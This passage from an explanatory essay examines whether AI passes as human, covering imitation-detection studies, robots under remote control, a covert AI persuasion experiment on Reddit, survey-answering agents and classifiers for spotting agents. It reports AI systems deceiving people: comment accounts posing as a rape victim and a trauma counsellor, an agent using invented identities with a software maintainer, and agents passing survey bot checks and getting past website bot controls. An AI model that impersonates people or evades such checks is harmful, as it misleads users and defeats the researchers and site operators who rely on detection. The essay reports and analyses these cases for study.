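The figures around 47% make judges look worse than guessing, but that is because the judges tended to answer "human". They called 54% of the machines' captions human, but also 67% of the captions that people had written. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, an earlier version of the paper, combine the two figures into one measure, which they call *imitation detectability*:

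$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{says human} \mid \text{human}) + P(\text{says machine} \mid \text{machine})\big]$$

If half of the responses come from machines, this is the judges' accuracy. It is about 57% for captions and conversations and 53% for word associations, so judges did only slightly better than chance. The 50% for gaze would mean that judges were guessing only if they also called half of the real recordings machine-made.

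Some of the 37 systems were very old by current standards, so the averages don't describe today's models. BlenderBot, a chatbot from before ChatGPT, did surprisingly well. When two AIs talked to each other, judges took BlenderBot for a person 67% of the time. In conversations between people, they took the participants for human 64% of the time. When BlenderBot talked to a person, its figure fell to 49%, perhaps because judges then had a person to compare it with.

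GPT-4o, released in 2024, performed all six tasks without special training for any of them. Antipov reports that its detectability ranged from 0.44 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. One general model can therefore imitate several different kinds of human response, at least when the judge sees only one finished example.

Simple AI judges, which used statistical patterns in the responses, told machines from people better than human judges did. In the object task, they correctly identified 72% of the machines' responses and 90% of the people's. For gaze, they identified 80% and 79%, whereas human judges had recognised only half of the machine recordings. The 33 AI experts whom Zhang and colleagues recruited for the language tasks also recognised machines better than ordinary judges did, so people can learn some of the clues.

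The judges in all these tests read or watched finished material. The researchers also built a phone app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo live, for up to 20 exchanges. Judges identified the machine in all ten conversations, a result that guessing would produce about once in a thousand attempts. They asked about family, personal experience and feelings, and the model's refusals to answer sometimes gave it away. Its typing speed and the length of its messages were also clues.

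Some of those clues had little to do with the model's ability. Judges no longer got everything right when the researchers repeated the test with 28 people and 188 tests, using Llama 3 70B with its safety restrictions switched off. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games, who met newer models with carefully written personas, gained little from asking about human experiences, so a question that exposes one model may not expose another.

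Zhang and colleagues also found that how well a system imitated people was only weakly related to its scores on standard performance measures. One captioning program can describe a picture accurately but in a way no person would, while another can make the same mistakes people do. Mitropolsky and colleagues found a closer connection, perhaps because their judges were language models and asked harder questions. A company that wants a system to seem human to ordinary human judges may need a different system from one that wants accurate answers.

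### Robots

Nobody would mistake a current household robot for a person at a glance. Appearance doesn't count in the Total Turing Test, which tests whether a robot can do what people do with objects and with each other.

Andon Labs tested part of this in *Butter-Bench* (2025), which had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner in an office and use it to bring somebody butter. The robot had to find the right package, notice if the person had moved, and wait until they had taken the butter before driving off. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The robot had no hands, so clumsiness can't explain the gap. The models struggled most with planning a route in several stages and understanding what the person needed.

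Robots with arms also have to pick things up. In a 2025 paper on its model π0.5, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not been trained in. This was an advance because a robot trained in only one kitchen will often fail in another, where the drawers open differently. But the company ran the evaluation itself, and tidying is a small part of what a person does at home.

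Claims about robots are easy to misread because a person may be controlling the machine. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. If NEO can't do a chore on its own, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset can see through its cameras and move its arms. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried it that month saw it do chores only under remote control.

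These results date from 2025, and robots may have improved a great deal since. With newer robots, it will still matter whether the AI or a remote operator did the work. If a robot does seven chores out of ten by itself and an operator steps in for the other three, its owner sees all ten done, but the AI's success rate is 70%. Judging the AI requires knowing how many chores it finished without help in a home it had not seen before.

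Remote operation shows what the hardware can do. If an operator can load a dishwasher through NEO's cameras and hands, the hardware is good enough for the job, and the missing part is the control that the operator supplies. A remotely operated robot might pass a test of humanlike behaviour, but only because a person was deciding what it did.

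## Can AI pass as a person online when nobody is running a test?

In the tests described so far, somebody eventually asked the judge who was human. Online, hardly anybody asks. That makes passing easier, because a clue that would give a machine away in a laboratory may mean little on a forum. By Bayes' rule, a reader who notices something odd should update like this:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{clue} \mid \text{machine})}{P(\text{clue} \mid \text{person})}$$

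Suppose a strangely tidy paragraph is ten times as likely to come from a machine as from a person. In a test where half the witnesses are machines, a judge who sees such a paragraph should be 91% sure that a machine wrote it. A forum reader who thinks that one commenter in a hundred is a machine should be only 9% sure, and will probably keep reading.

But an online account usually has to last longer than a test. It has a history that anyone can look up, contacts who remember what it told them, and commitments to keep, whereas a witness in a five-minute game needs no past. A supplier who has emailed the same buyer about wheel hubs for six months isn't wondering whether the buyer is human, but may still telephone, suggest meeting at a trade fair, or mention a promise the buyer made in the spring.

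### The Reddit experiment

The best-known field evidence comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without telling anyone. Their short summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the design.

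The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also saw another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a version of GPT-4o further trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher then checked the winning reply for harmful content.

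The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were not later deleted. The personalised comments won a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human comments.

The comparison with people favours the AI, because each of its comments was the best of 16 attempts, while the human figure covers every direct reply, including careless ones. The study also randomly assigned only which of the three kinds of AI comment was used, not whether a reply came from the AI or a person. Still, the personalised comments did better than 98% of the forum's most successful debaters, so the AI was clearly persuasive by the forum's standards.

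The researchers also say that no user ever raised the concern that an AI had written the comments, which matters more for the question of passing as a person. That is their own account, and some users may have kept suspicions to themselves, since accusing a stranger of being a bot is awkward in a forum that prides itself on civil debate. The accounts were also only "semi-automated", and because a person read every comment, it is hard to say how the software would have done alone.

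The accounts' histories seem to have caused them little trouble with other users. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments in total, and *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) gives the number of accounts as 34, or about 52 comments each. If every comment had a 1% chance of containing an obvious giveaway, about 41% of the accounts would have posted at least one by the end. But someone who read a single comment would have had only a 1% chance of seeing one, so a long history would have exposed an account only to someone who read through it.

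### What became of the study

The forum's moderators told its users about the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject's importance justified this and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

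Few outsiders accepted this. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are arguing with other people. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* drew attention to the guesses about users' personal characteristics, and Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about possible profiling.

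It is still unclear who was responsible. The researchers' summary says the university's ethics committee approved the study. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the committee had called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules. The university says responsibility lies with the researchers because the lead researcher left before the experiment began. But according to the moderators, the university had issued the principal investigator a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important.

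Reddit then made what it called formal legal demands, and the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers apologised and took their findings offline. The numbers therefore come from a preliminary summary, and a fuller account is unlikely.

The episode also helps to explain why there is so little evidence of this kind. People who know they are in a study of deception behave differently, so researchers who ask for consent can no longer observe how people normally behave. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation, describe a compromise, summarised by Swissinfo, in which researchers can tell people that they are in a study, disguise its exact purpose, and explain everything afterwards. Tavus did something similar in its one-minute video calls.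 But this works only with people who have agreed to take part in a study, which a forum's users have not done.

### Agents with accounts of their own

The Reddit software wrote comments for accounts that people supervised, but an agent that runs a business has to deal with strangers more independently. Luna, Andon Labs' shopkeeper, had to tell a job applicant that it was an AI when the applicant asked to see its face. That is an ordinary request and hard to avoid in a video interview. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent it was testing had used invented identities with a real software maintainer, who rejected its code.

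In business dealings like these, seeming human matters less than it does in a Turing test. A supplier who gets paid on time has little reason to investigate the buyer, and a maintainer can reject bad code without considering who wrote it. The agent's mistakes are therefore likely to cause trouble before anyone questions its identity.

### Agents that answer surveys

An AI can pass as a person much more easily in an online survey, where respondents are anonymous, the questions are fixed, and nobody follows up on a strange answer or remembers the respondent a month later. Political scientists, psychologists and market researchers rely on these surveys, which have long included checks to catch careless respondents and simple bots.

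Those checks no longer stop a capable agent. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, which came out in 2025 in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, Westwood built an agent that answers surveys by itself. He tested it on instruction-following tasks, logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", which are questions meant to expose a machine, such as ones a model can answer but most people can't. The agent passed 99.8% of the time. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a person.

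This shows that an agent can pass the usual checks, but not how many agents are answering surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in a reply that Westwood and others overstate their case and conflate different risks. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026. One of its authors works for Prolific, which recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it, so both have an interest in the answer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little sign of chatbots in survey data so far. Two of the study's authors also work for Prolific, but Natalia Pinzón, who studies survey integrity at the University of California, Davis, and was not involved, called it "rigorous".

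Pinzón also said that the problem is broader than AI, because people cheat too, sometimes with a language model's help. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes earlier research in which Litman found that many apparent bots were people abroad who knew little English and filled in surveys for money. A survey company that removes every response that looks automated will therefore lose some real people, and it may well keep the agent, whose answers are sensible and consistent.

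### What software finds in the text

Software often detects differences that people miss. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine language models write one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit, each in the style of a particular user. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and AI-written replies and tested it on replies not used in training.

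When the models had a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. After the researchers tried to make the models sound more like the users, the classifier was still right about 70% to 80% of the time. The most useful signals included toxic language, word and message length, and, on X, hashtags and emojis. Emotional tone was the most persistent difference. A model with 70 billion parameters was no more human-like than models about a tenth of its size.

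Those percentages are for a single sentence, but an account posts many. If a classifier is right about each reply 75% of the time, and its errors are independent, a majority verdict on 11 replies will be right about 97% of the time. The errors won't be fully independent, since a person who writes like a machine will do so every day. Even so, software that reads an account's whole history has a large advantage over a user who reads one comment.

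The study doesn't show how well such software would detect current models. All the models in it were freely available ones from 2025 or earlier, and nearly all were small. The classifier was also trained on text from the same models and platforms it was tested on. The operators of a real website don't know which model they are looking for, and GPTZero's poor results with ELIZA show how badly a detector can do with an unfamiliar kind of machine.

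### What software finds in the browsing

A website can also observe how a visitor uses its pages. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded visitors' typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Seven browsing agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, each used it about 1,000 times to book a flight, shop or write in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks, repeating each one until they had done it three times.

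The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, whereas people's moved across the page. People also typed more slowly and far less evenly. A classifier that used only this behaviour could tell the seven agents and the students apart almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. (F1 combines how many of the true cases a classifier finds with how often its identifications are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Using technical details of the visitor's browser and computer instead, such as fonts and screen size, gave an F1 score of only 0.82.

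The behavioural score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 when the classifier was tested on a task it hadn't been trained on. Adding the technical details raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. These scores also count confusing one agent with another as an error, so the drop doesn't show that the classifier mistook more agents for people.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also found that mouse and keyboard patterns differ between types of agent, but its results conflict with those of *FP-Agent*. It recorded real mouse movement from agents that work from screenshots, and described the behaviour of one agent, Skyvern, as human-like. In *FP-Agent*, Skyvern's pointer jumped like all the others. The two studies may have used different versions or measured movement differently. Signals that identify agents today may stop working within a year, and Wang and colleagues expect an arms race.

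*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) compared twelve people with three agents and six simple scripts over 720 visits to shopping pages. Four classifiers told them apart with an average accuracy of 95.8% on tasks the classifiers hadn't been trained on. Twelve people are far too few to represent everyone who shops online, including people who use a screen reader or have a tremor.

An accuracy of 95.8% is also less useful when agents are rare. Suppose that 100 of a site's 10,000 visitors are agents, and that a detector correctly classifies 95.8% of the agents and 95.8% of the people. It would flag 96 agents and 416 people, so a site that blocked every flagged visitor would turn away more than four people for each agent it stopped.

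Some websites now welcome AI agents but want to keep out scripts that flood them with junk. Xu and Li propose that visitors to these sites prove a language model is involved. An agent on such a site has no reason to pass as a person.

### Not noticed and not distinguishable

The Reddit comments went unnoticed, but nobody has shown that they were indistinguishable from human ones. Showing that would require a test in which judges had to tell the two apart. The distinguishing advantage could be large even in a forum where nobody suspected anything, because users who don't wonder whether a comment was written by an AI don't use the clues available to them.

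Reddit may have noticed more than its users did. Alpert and Adams report that the company removed 21 of the 34 accounts. Platforms remove accounts for many reasons, so this doesn't establish that Reddit's software recognised AI writing, but it does suggest that most of these accounts looked wrong to somebody with access to more than the text.

Detection also depends on whether anyone uses the available tools. Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites, offers free controls against AI bots. When Wang and colleagues turned these on, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks, even though they were easy to distinguish with the right measurements. The seventh, Manus, was probably blocked because it identifies itself.

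### Disclosure

If people can't be relied on to notice a machine, the alternative is to require someone to tell them. In the European Union, the main provision on this is Article 50 of the AI Act. Such rules can change what law-abiding companies do by default, and some companies act without waiting for a requirement. Tavus, for example, is planning a notice for its video avatar. The rules do much less about someone who intends to deceive, because enforcing them requires finding out that an account belongs to a machine, which is the original problem.

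Technical forms of disclosure have the same weakness. With Web Bot Auth, an agent cryptographically signs its requests to a website so the site can check who operates the agent. A signature is hard to forge, but signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list several well-known agents that don't take part. Xu and Li add that an ordinary script can use an agent's credentials, so a valid signature doesn't prove that a request came from a language model.

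Online communities can also set their own rules. r/ChangeMyView had rules against AI-generated comments, but its members didn't learn that researchers had been breaking them for months until the researchers admitted it.
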